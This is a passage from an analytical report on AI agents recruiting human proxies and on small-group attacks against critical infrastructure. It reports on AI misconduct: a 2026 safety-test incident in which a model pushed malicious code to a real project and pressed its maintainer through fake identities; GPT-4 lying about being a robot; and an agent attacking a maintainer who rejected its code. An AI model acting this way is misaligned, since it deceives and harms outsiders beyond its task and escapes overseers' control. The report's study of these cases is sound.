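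Recruiting committed volunteers carries a different risk, which is that a police informer could pose as one. Thomas Hegghammer's *The Recruiter's Dilemma* (2013) examines how al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia dealt with this in the early 2000s. They looked for signs of sincerity that were hard to fake, and relied heavily on a candidate's known past and on mutual acquaintances.

A hypothetical example shows how much a good sign can help. Suppose 100 people volunteer and five are informers. If a group picks ten at random, the chance that it lets in at least one informer is about 40 percent. Now suppose 76 of the 95 sincere volunteers show the sign, but only one of the five informers does. If the group picks its ten at random from these 77, the chance falls to about 13 percent. However, the group also rules out the 19 sincere volunteers who don't show the sign. If informers can fake the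 sign as easily as sincere volunteers can show it, the chance stays at about 40 percent.

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale when they use rebels to fight for them. In *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, Idean Salehyan (2010) treats this as a bargain in which the government saves soldiers' lives and avoids some of the blame but gives up control, so the rebels may take the weapons and fight a different war. Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood (2014) argue that foreign money also frees rebels from needing the goodwill of local people. They link abuse of civilians to the kind of government that pays, and argue that several sponsors are worse than one because no single sponsor can restrain the group by cutting off its funds.

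Loose control has some advantages for a sponsor. Kempkey and colleagues think it helped contain Cold War proxy conflicts, because a patron could plausibly deny responsibility for what its clients did. Unreliable proxies are a serious problem for a sponsor that wants a particular result on a particular day, but they may matter little to one that mainly wants disruption.

### Russia's hired saboteurs

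Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the best-documented recent case of a distant employer directing hired strangers. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said in October 2024 that European countries had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats since the invasion, most of them spies. Having lost many of their professionals, Russian services turned to criminals and people they found online, who were often short of money and sometimes did not know whom they were working for.

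Counts differ because researchers define the incidents differently. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press, using a wider definition, had counted 145 incidents by December 2025 that Western officials linked to Russia. The Slovak think tank GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague identified 110 incidents by July 2025. They also identified 131 people involved, at least 35 of whom had criminal records.

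All of these counts depend on someone connecting an incident to Russia. Police investigate an unexplained warehouse fire more thoroughly once they have heard of such a campaign, so some of the early growth may reflect closer investigation. The counts also miss hired amateurs who take the money and disappear, so the failure rate is unknown and probably high.

Court cases show the principal-agent problem. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Dylan Earl, who organised the fire for the Russian mercenary group Wagner, was about 20. In messages from the case, his handler complained that Earl had acted without approval and so could not be paid. A British court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison in October 2025, and five other men also went to prison. Lithuanian prosecutors said that a Ukrainian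 teenager who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW.

A few incidents did much more damage. A fire in May 2024 destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre with about 1,400 small businesses, and the Polish government concluded a year later that Russian intelligence had ordered it. Other operations have damaged railways and parcel depots. Most incidents have been small, and the campaign has killed very few people.

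McCallum argued that relying on proxies made Russian operations less professional. Proxies also lack diplomatic immunity, so the state can arrest them, whereas it could only expel an intelligence officer with immunity. But investigating even amateurs takes time. The head of one large European intelligence service told the Associated Press that investigating Russian interference now took as much of the service's time as terrorism.

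No European government has publicly reduced its support for Ukraine because of the sabotage. Poland responded by closing Russia's remaining consulates one by one, and the European Union restricted the movements of Russian diplomats. Changing policy on Ukraine may not have been the main aim, and the public record would not show private effects, such as a firm quietly stopping shipments of supplies. Still, if the campaign was meant to coerce, it has achieved very little for its size.

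Russia also has intelligence services, a budget and a territory where its handlers are safe from arrest. If a state with these advantages has obtained disruption but no visible concession from hired strangers, a small adversary using the same kind of people should not expect more from each of them.

Iran has made similar use of criminals. McCallum said in the same speech that British authorities had responded to 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots since January 2022. In the United States, a jury in 2025 convicted two members of an Eastern European crime group of plotting to murder the Iranian-American journalist Masih Alinejad in New York for a promised $500,000. The gunman they hired testified against them. Australia expelled Iran's ambassador in August 2025 after its security service concluded that Iran had used criminals to arrange two antisemitic arson attacks.

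Groups without state backing can pay people to commit violence. In 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a task force against gangs that hire people, many of them very young, to commit violent crimes for others. The task force reported 193 arrests in its first six months. Of these, 63 people were suspected of carrying out or planning violence and 84 of recruiting. Arrest figures reflect police priorities as well as how the gangs work, but they suggest that recruiting takes a lot of labour, which software might do more cheaply.

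### How well AI persuades

AI systems are now better than expert humans at changing people's opinions in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

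| Persuader | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win a £1,000 prize. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

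The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

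These participants had agreed to have the conversation. Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that has to wait for an opening. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

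The covert chatbot may have failed mainly because people rarely raised the subject, so even arguments as good as those in the open conversation could have had little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Tadepalli reasons that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use persuasive AI, so its effects ought to be visible, and he finds no evidence of them. Covert influence is hard to observe, so this lack of evidence counts less against AI persuasion than a failed experiment would. But the experiment by Velez and colleagues supports one likely explanation he gives for the missing effects, which is that attention is scarcer than good arguments.

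### Why an opinion is not a crime

A study participant loses nothing by changing an opinion. A donation costs a little, but it is legal, and Save the Children is a charity people already know and trust. Someone who agrees to commit a crime risks years in prison for an employer who may never pay. To recruit that person, a persuader would have to change their beliefs about q and r in the inequality, and they have good reasons to doubt whatever a stranger says about either.

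AI's advantage in producing large numbers of factual claims helps in an argument about tax policy, but it is less obviously useful when the listener's main worry is whether the other party is a police officer. Writing 300 words in a second may even make a stranger seem more suspicious. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments on policy opinions mostly tested persuasion, but getting people to help with a crime without knowing it would depend on deception.

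A serious objection to taking comfort from this is that the experiments measure average effects, while a recruiter needs only a few people. An AI agent that talks to 10,000 strangers could recruit ten of them even if the average shift were zero, and it could ignore the 9,990 who refuse. But it could not ignore the people who report it, and their number grows as it approaches more people.

Some experiments come closer to testing whether people will do something wrong because a machine tells them to. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged lying increased it as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a person, even when participants knew the source. Konrad Maj, Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Doliński used a humanoid robot as the experimenter in a version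 of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. About 90 percent of participants followed its instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, a rate similar to that with a human experimenter.

These studies show that people follow instructions from a machine almost as readily as instructions from a person when the setting seems legitimate. They do not show that people would commit a serious crime for an unknown AI. The lies were small and carried no penalty, and participants in the obedience study were in a university laboratory, where they could assume that someone responsible had approved the procedure.

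There are also real cases in which an AI encouraged someone before a violent crime. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion, which responded approvingly when he told it his plan. Chail was mentally ill and had formed the intention himself, so the case is evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a person's existing plan, but not that it can recruit someone to carry out a plan of its own.

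### AI agents that hire people

The earliest well-known case of an AI hiring a person comes from a 2023 safety test of GPT-4. With a researcher's help, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The job took moments and seemed harmless, so the worker had little reason to refuse.

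In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for physical errands. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days. A *Wired* reporter who offered his services found little real work, and much of what he was offered was publicity for AI companies. The site therefore had many willing workers but little real demand from agents. This evidence covers only the first weeks of one site, and demand may have grown as agents improved.

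Agents have also tried pressure instead of payment. Anthropic (2026) cites an incident in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. He did not reverse it, and he wrote publicly about the incident.

None of these people knowingly committed a crime for an AI, so the hardest kind of recruitment remains untested. The evidence covers only innocent errands, deception and public pressure.

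### The test of July 2026

The most detailed record of an AI trying to use people against their own interests is the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. Testers left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

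In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports.

In the worst run, the task instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried permitted approaches, failed, and then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It created fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. A member of the public became suspicious, examined the code in an isolated environment and warned the project. The model responded by vouching for the change under another invented identity. The maintainer refused, but the model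 kept pressing until it used up its computing budget and the run ended.

The maintainer was meant to be an unwitting proxy whose approval would carry out a step the model could not take alone. The attempt failed when one of the people involved saw what was happening and told the others, which is often how human proxies fail their employers. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

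Both organisations then replayed the run in simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did. At the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*) started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four edits, when they asked the model separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it did not attack in 22 of 25 samples.

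Anthropic's replays gave a partly different result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13 percent. Similar information had little effect once the attack was under way. The model stopped unprompted in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the record made clear it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that the model had built up a kind of momentum. That would also explain why the institute's edits, made when the attack was nearly ready, had so little effect on what the model did.

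Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in motivated reasoning. It often justified continuing the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, which did not follow from the evidence. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid justification they found supported continuing the attack. They acknowledge that they do not know enough about the model's training to confirm the cause.

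Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not previously seen this kind of social engineering against real people. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had already attributed this and other incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The institute accepted some responsibility because its settings had partly enabled the behaviour.

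To see whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was 1 percent or lower for the other four, which included Anthropic's newer models. But these newer models also showed much more awareness that they might be in an alignment test, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had really improved. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of samples its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated.

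The models also held back for different reasons. Opus 5 and the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it was mainly stopped by practical obstacles, such as being unable to set up an account. Models held back mainly by such obstacles will probably attack more often as they become more capable.

### What changes when the employer is an AI

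Talking to people costs an AI agent almost nothing, and one system can hold thousands of conversations at once, but human proxies still want to be paid. One job at the €10,000 promised in Vilnius costs nearly as much as a year's rent on the small machine an escaped agent might run on. An agent that relied on proxies would therefore need far more income than one that only kept itself running, unless it could deceive people into helping for free.

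Low costs also encourage recruiters to approach many people, and this is where an AI differs most from a careful human recruiter. Suppose an AI approaches 10,000 strangers, one in 1,000 agrees, and half of those who agree do the job. If one in 100 strangers reports the approach, the AI gets five completed jobs and 100 reports, or 20 reports per job. Doubling its persuasiveness would cut that ratio to ten. A human recruiter who approaches a few trusted acquaintances might get one job done with no reports.

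Many of those reports would produce no results, because police receive large numbers of complaints about suspicious messages. How much 100 reports matter depends on whether anyone connects them, which would be easier because copies of one model tend to write and plan alike.

An AI agent mostly cannot use Hegghammer's solution to the problem of trust. It has no childhood friends who can vouch for a candidate, and it meets people through text and images that an informer can fabricate, perhaps with the help of another AI. Recruits, in turn, cannot tell whether their employer is a criminal, a police officer or a machine. An agent could try to earn trust through a long series of small, honest transactions. This would take time and leave a record, though the delay may not matter to a system that can wait.

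An anonymous agent also has more trouble than a gang convincing recruits that it will pay. A gang has a reputation in its neighbourhood and will be there next month, whereas an anonymous agent can vanish. If it pays an advance, its recruits can vanish with the money. Regular lawful work would raise q, as it does for any employer with a good record, but people who expect lawful work may leave when they learn what the job has become. Fear is even less effective for an agent that cannot abduct anyone or keep them in a camp. It could threaten to expose a recruit's secret or to hire someone else to hurt the recruit, but the second threat depends on another proxy.

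A recruit's betrayal does less damage to an AI agent than to a human organiser in one respect. A captured recruit can identify a human organiser, who then goes to prison. A recruit who has known an AI agent only as an account can give the police messages and payment records, which may lead to a machine, but not to the copies running elsewhere. Russia's handlers already have similar protection because they live beyond the reach of European courts. Their campaign continued despite many arrests, but it still depended on unreliable recruits who burned buildings too early and informed on one another.

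Kempkey and colleagues think AI could shorten the decades of training, funding and supply relationships that proxy networks have required. They are less confident in this than in any other way they expect AI to affect terrorism, because AI has not yet enabled coordination between groups that was previously infeasible. The Russian case is also a reason for caution, because Russia could already find strangers online quickly and cheaply but lacked the long relationships that make proxies competent and loyal.

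People who misuse AI can supply some of what the system lacks. A militant group that uses AI to translate or sort messages still has members who can meet a candidate and know the candidate's family. The group might save much labour without relying on software for its security.

The proxies most likely to follow an AI system's directions may be people who do not know they are proxies and whom the system never had to recruit. In Bollinger and colleagues' scenario of institutional compromise, a defence ministry's staff carry out a logistics system's decisions because that is their job. The ministry pays them, has already vetted them, and has told them that the system is legitimate. They resemble the participants in the robot obedience experiment, who acted on a machine's instructions in a setting they trusted. Each instruction may also look ordinary on its own, so an employee would have much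 less to report than the maintainer did in July 2026.

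## Attacks on critical infrastructure

Most of Russia's hired saboteurs damaged one building at a time. Attacking critical infrastructure, meaning the systems that supply electricity, water, fuel, transport and communications, seems to let an attacker do far more damage for the same effort, because thousands of people may depend on one site. Small groups have interrupted these services many times, but it is much less clear that they can keep a service down for long, or that they gain anything by doing so.

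### Customer-hours

A simple way to compare outages is to multiply the number of customers who lost service by the hours they went without it. A customer is a household or business with its own connection, so the number of people affected is higher than the number of customers.

In December 2015, hackers working for Russia cut off electricity in western Ukraine. The usual estimate is that about 225,000 customers lost power. All of them had it back within six hours, so the loss was at most 1.35 million customer-hours (225,000 × 6). In December 2022, sabotage in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers. Repairs took about four days, so the loss was at most about 4.3 million customer-hours (45,000 × 96).

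These are upper limits because operators reconnect customers in stages. An arson attack in Berlin in January 2026 shows how much difference this makes. According to TRT World's *Power returns to Berlin after historic blackout, longest since World War II* (2026), it cut off about 45,000 homes and more than 2,000 businesses in freezing weather. The city's grid operator, in Stromnetz Berlin's *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026), put the length of the outage at around 100 hours. Multiplying the two gives 4.7 million customer-hours. But some 7,000 customers had power again after about 20 hours, as Bernama's *Power Restored to 7,000 Berlin Homes After Suspected Arson Attack* (2026) reports. After about 78 hours, roughly 26,000 were still waiting, according to the operator's update *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). If reconnection went steadily between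 those times, the total was

43,500 × 20 + 33,000 × 58 + 13,000 × 22 ≈ 3.1 million customer-hours

where each first number is the average number of customers without power during that stage. The true loss was probably about a third lower than the simple multiplication suggests.

| Outage | Customers at the start | Longest time without power | Customer-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | 225,000 | 6 hours | 1.4 million |
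| Moore County, December 2022 | 45,000 | about 96 hours | 4.3 million |
| Berlin, September 2025 | 50,000 | about 60 hours | 3.0 million |
| Berlin, January 2026 | 47,000 | about 100 hours | 4.7 million |

The figures for September 2025, when arsonists struck another part of Berlin, come from Euronews (2026).

The Ukrainian outage affected by far the most customers but caused the fewest customer-hours of lost power, even though a state's hackers carried out the attack. Staff restored the supply by switching to manual control, while crews in Berlin and Moore County had to repair physical damage. How long an outage lasts depends heavily on the repair work, which the attacker doesn't control.

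None of these losses was large for the country concerned. German customers lose power for about 12 minutes in an average year, according to the federal regulator, or 10 million customer-hours across roughly 50 million customers. The January attack added nearly a third of that total, and almost all of the added loss fell on 0.1 percent of customers. American customers went without power for an average of 5.5 hours in 2022, largely because of storms. The Moore County attack accounted for about half a percent of the national total.

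Customer-hours don't account for how much each hour matters. The customers in Berlin included 74 care facilities, where a cold night without electricity is far more dangerous than it is in an empty office. The measure also omits fear and the cost of guarding every similar site afterwards.

Damage to the grid does not always interrupt supply to customers. On 1 September 2026, sabotage in the Rhineland took five power-station units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts offline, hours after a separate attack in eastern Germany. The grid operator said that supply to consumers was unaffected, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026). A week later, police arrested a 48-year-old man. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that the interior minister believed a single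 climate extremist was responsible, although officials had at first been unable to rule out a foreign power. If the minister was right, one person disconnected as much capacity as several large power stations provide without interrupting supply to consumers.

### How far failures spread

Some researchers have argued that a small attack could set off a much larger failure. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) presents the best-known model of this. It has two networks, such as a power grid and the communications system that controls it, and each point depends on a partner in the other network. A point fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. One failure can therefore spread back and forth between the networks until the process stops or almost nothing is left.

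For networks with random connections, the model gives exact thresholds. If each point has k connections on average and points fail at random, a single network holds together as long as more than 1/k of its points survive. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.46/k. With four connections per point, a single network can lose up to 75 percent of its points before it falls apart, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing 39 percent of the points in one network. The pair's collapse is also sudden, so a system close to the threshold may look healthy.

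Dependence makes the networks more fragile in this model, but a random loss of 39 percent is still far more than any small group has caused. Deliberate attacks could need fewer failures than random ones. More importantly, the model assumes that failures spread between neighbours. Electricity moves through the whole network according to physical laws, so one failure may cause another far away, or none at all.

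Paul Hines and colleagues tested this difference in 2010 and found that measures based only on a grid's connections could misrepresent its vulnerability. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) then compared the interdependent-network model with more realistic models of a power grid and its communications. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the grid and its communications made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications to contain a failure, a benefit the simpler interdependent-network model leaves out.

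Large blackouts still happen without anyone attacking the grid. One in August 2003 reached about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and one in April 2025 cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. If 35 million Spanish and Portuguese customers lost power for eight hours on average, the loss was 280 million customer-hours, about 60 times the upper limit for the Berlin outage in January 2026.

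These accidents show that failures can spread across a country, but not that an attacker could make this happen at will. They happened under unusual conditions that the operators had not recognised in time. However, a committee of the US National Academies concluded in a 2012 report that a well-planned attack could leave large regions short of power for weeks or months, though no small group has come close to doing this.

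### What attackers have gained

The Berlin arsonists gained publicity but did not visibly change the policies they opposed. Some politicians responded by demanding more spending to protect the city's infrastructure. In the German sabotage suspect's case, letters found at the sites justified the attacks as part of the fight against fossil fuels, but there is no sign that Germany changed its energy policy in response.

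Companies are easier to coerce than governments. In May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company stopped the pipeline for five days and paid about $4.4 million. Paying was much cheaper than a longer shutdown, and it did not require the company to change any policy or admit that the criminals were right. The American authorities recovered about half the money within a month, and DarkSide announced that it was closing. An AI agent that needed income might find this sort of crime more useful than pressuring a government, but it would also attract a government's attention.

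Militants in Nigeria's Niger Delta used disruption to win concessions from the government. From 2006, they attacked the oil industry and kidnapped its workers, demanding a larger share of oil revenue for the region. By mid-2009, the country's oil output had fallen by more than a quarter, or roughly 700,000 barrels a day. Oil paid for most of the government's budget. After a military offensive failed to end the attacks, President Umaru Yar'Adua offered an amnesty. About 30,000 people eventually joined the programme, which paid each of them 65,000 naira a month, then worth a little over $400.

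At about $60 a barrel, the missing oil was worth some $15 billion a year, while the monthly payments cost around $150 million. Even with training and administration added, the government had an obvious financial reason to pay. Production recovered afterwards. In 2016, after the government cut the programme's budget, a new group attacked the industry, output fell sharply again, and the government restored the money.

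The militants had thousands of fighters and hideouts in the Delta's creeks. They also had income from stolen oil, friends among local politicians and a population with real grievances. Nigeria's government did not fully control the region, so it does not meet the definition of a capable state. Even so, the militants did not win the larger share of oil revenue they had demanded. The government paid the fighters to stop but did not settle the dispute.

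The Houthis in Yemen attacked more than 100 merchant ships between November 2023 and January 2025, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half, and Egypt estimated it lost about $7 billion in canal revenue in 2024. Most ships that avoided the Red Sea had never been attacked, but their owners and insurers judged the longer route around Africa worth the cost, which multiplied the effect of each attack.

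The United States bombed the Houthis for about seven weeks in the spring of 2025, then agreed through Omani mediators to stop if they left American ships alone. This was a real but narrow concession from the world's strongest military power. The agreement did not cover Israel, whose war in Gaza continued for another five months. The Houthis had also governed most of Yemen's population for years, had missiles and drones from Iran, and held part of the Red Sea coast. Ships sailing from Asia to the Suez Canal must pass that coast after entering the sea through a strait only about 30 kilometres wide. The American government could stop bombing without giving up anything at home, as great powers have often done in distant wars.

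Neither movement was a small adversary by the time it gained anything. Both could also repeat their attacks for years, because the state could not easily remove them from the places they held. Someone who destroys one piece of equipment and then has to hide can't threaten repeated attacks in the same way. A threat also works better when the victim can stop the damage by paying or withdrawing, and both governments could do so without giving up very much.

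### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid

Since October 2022, Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity system with missiles and drones on a scale that no small group could approach. The International Energy Agency estimated in September 2024 that Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage or Russian occupation. In November 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said more than ten million people were without power. If each went without power for eight hours that day, the loss was 80 million person-hours. The Berlin blackout, which affected about 100,000 people, caused a total loss of at most ten million person-hours.

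Russia's attacks killed people, damaged Ukraine's economy and forced Ukraine to divert air defences from the front. But by early 2026, in the fourth winter of the campaign, its government had not surrendered or accepted Russia's main demands. In March 2025, after American mediation, the two governments agreed to a 30-day pause in strikes on energy sites. Ukraine had something to offer in return because it was attacking Russian oil refineries by then. The pause did not resolve the dispute over territory, and each side soon accused the other of breaking it.

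This result fits older evidence on air power. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) examined twentieth-century bombing campaigns and argued that punishing civilians rarely makes a government concede, because modern states can endure great hardship for aims they consider vital.

Ukraine's resistance is a limited guide to smaller disputes, because its government was fighting for the country's survival and foreign allies supplied money and replacement equipment. A government might give way sooner over something it cares less about, such as releasing a prisoner. But Ukraine's experience counts heavily against threat models in which a small adversary attacks the grid to make a state hand over territory or power. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid for years with far more force than a small adversary could, and those attacks did not make Ukraine hand over either.

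### Speed, intensity and control

Cyberattacks have usually disappointed even strong states, although they once seemed likely to give weak actors a cheaper way to achieve the same effects. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) attributes the disappointing results partly to the need for secrecy. An attacker who wants to use someone else's system against its owner has to understand that system and stay hidden long enough to affect it. If the owner notices, the attacker usually loses access.

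This creates a conflict between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an attacker gets from starting preparation to producing the effect. Intensity combines how severe the effect is with how many targets it reaches. Control covers both the system and the consequences. Less preparation leaves more room for mistakes, attacking more targets means more people might notice, and more careful work takes longer. Maschmeyer expects a gain in one aim to cause losses in the other two, and thinks an attacker can maximise at most two at once.

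He tested the theory on five operations in Ukraine that he attributes to Russian-sponsored groups. Russia was highly skilled and knew its neighbour well, so the limits should have been weaker there than almost anywhere else.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | about 3 months | Systems down for up to 20 hours, with the vote unaffected |
| Power outage, 2015 | 19 months | Power restored within 6 hours |
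| Power outage, 2016 | 31 months | Power restored within 75 minutes, overnight |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Ukraine's GDP reduced by about 0.5 percent, with damage in 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected, most of them in Russia |

NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data, is the best evidence for the trade-off. It was quick to prepare and disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, but its makers lost control of it. It hit Russia's own state oil company, and the United States later imposed sanctions and charged six Russian officers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, while Ukraine's loss was estimated at half a percent of its $110 billion economy, or about $550 million. The two estimates measure different things, but they suggest that most of the damage fell on countries Russia was not trying to hurt. The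 makers of BadRabbit, a later program, tried to keep it under control, and it achieved very little.

The 2016 outage fits the theory less well. Maschmeyer gives the operation a high score for intensity because the hackers' program could in theory have done lasting damage, but it did not, and the outage was shorter than the one in 2015. Judged by its results, the operation was slow, weak and poorly controlled. That is evidence that such operations are hard, but not that the hackers traded one strength for another. The theory would also be hard to disprove, because there are only five cases and almost any failure counts as a loss of control.

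Healey argued in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors in concluding that cyber operations are of limited use. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that states can use cyber operations in many settings but face the trade-off in all of them, because the operations rely on secrecy. He added that the operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A patient attacker with modest aims would therefore have the best prospects.

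Later events give the theory some support. In December 2023, Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Even a one-day outage for all of them would total 576 million customer-hours, far more than any of the power outages, though an hour without a mobile phone usually matters less than an hour without heating. The hackers achieved a severe effect on their chosen target, but slowly. Ukraine's security service said they had been inside the company's systems since at least May. Kyivstar restored its services in about a week, and the attack had no obvious effect on the war.

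The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks in December 2025 on more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and on a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The attackers, whose only aim was destruction, struck during snowstorms and low temperatures. They had spent a long time inside the large plant's systems, but its security software blocked their final attempt. Electricity production and heat supply continued throughout. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also briefly shut down a second plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The staff responded quickly, and nobody lost heating.

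The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attacks to Russia's domestic security service, while two security companies attributed them to a different group. Under either attribution, experienced hackers prepared for a long time and aimed for severe damage, but did not cut off any households. Maschmeyer would predict roughly this result for an operation against an important and well-watched target.

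The record mainly covers operations that attackers carried out or someone discovered, so it leaves out access that attackers are saving for later. In February 2024, American agencies said that hackers working for China had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Nobody knows how well that access would work in a war. Russia's operations in Ukraine can't settle the question, because Russia was using its access as it gained it rather than saving it.

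### AI in attacks so far

Attackers were using AI widely by late 2026, but the public evidence is more about break-ins and theft than interrupted services. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The centre judged the attacks to be faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

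On 5 December the FBI issued a warning titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). A presidential order requires American agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. The warning describes "largely automated cyberattacks" since at least October on organisations in several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The activity ranges from searching for targets to stealing data. The FBI named no perpetrators (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). Skinner also reports that widespread technology outages hit the United States in the preceding weeks, and that officials blamed most of them on technical faults.

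Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, describes an earlier warning, an August advisory about unidentified hackers who were using AI to examine industrial equipment in the United States and develop ways to attack it. The agencies called this "an active threat" and said it could lead to disruption or damage. They were describing preparation, which took from a few months to more than two years in Maschmeyer's cases, so the absence of a major outage a few months later is weak evidence that none will follow.

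Small groups have to wait for the best systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Defenders with access to the closed models can use those months to find and repair faults. But the delay is shorter than most of the preparation times in Maschmeyer's table, and it may be too short for a utility to replace old equipment.

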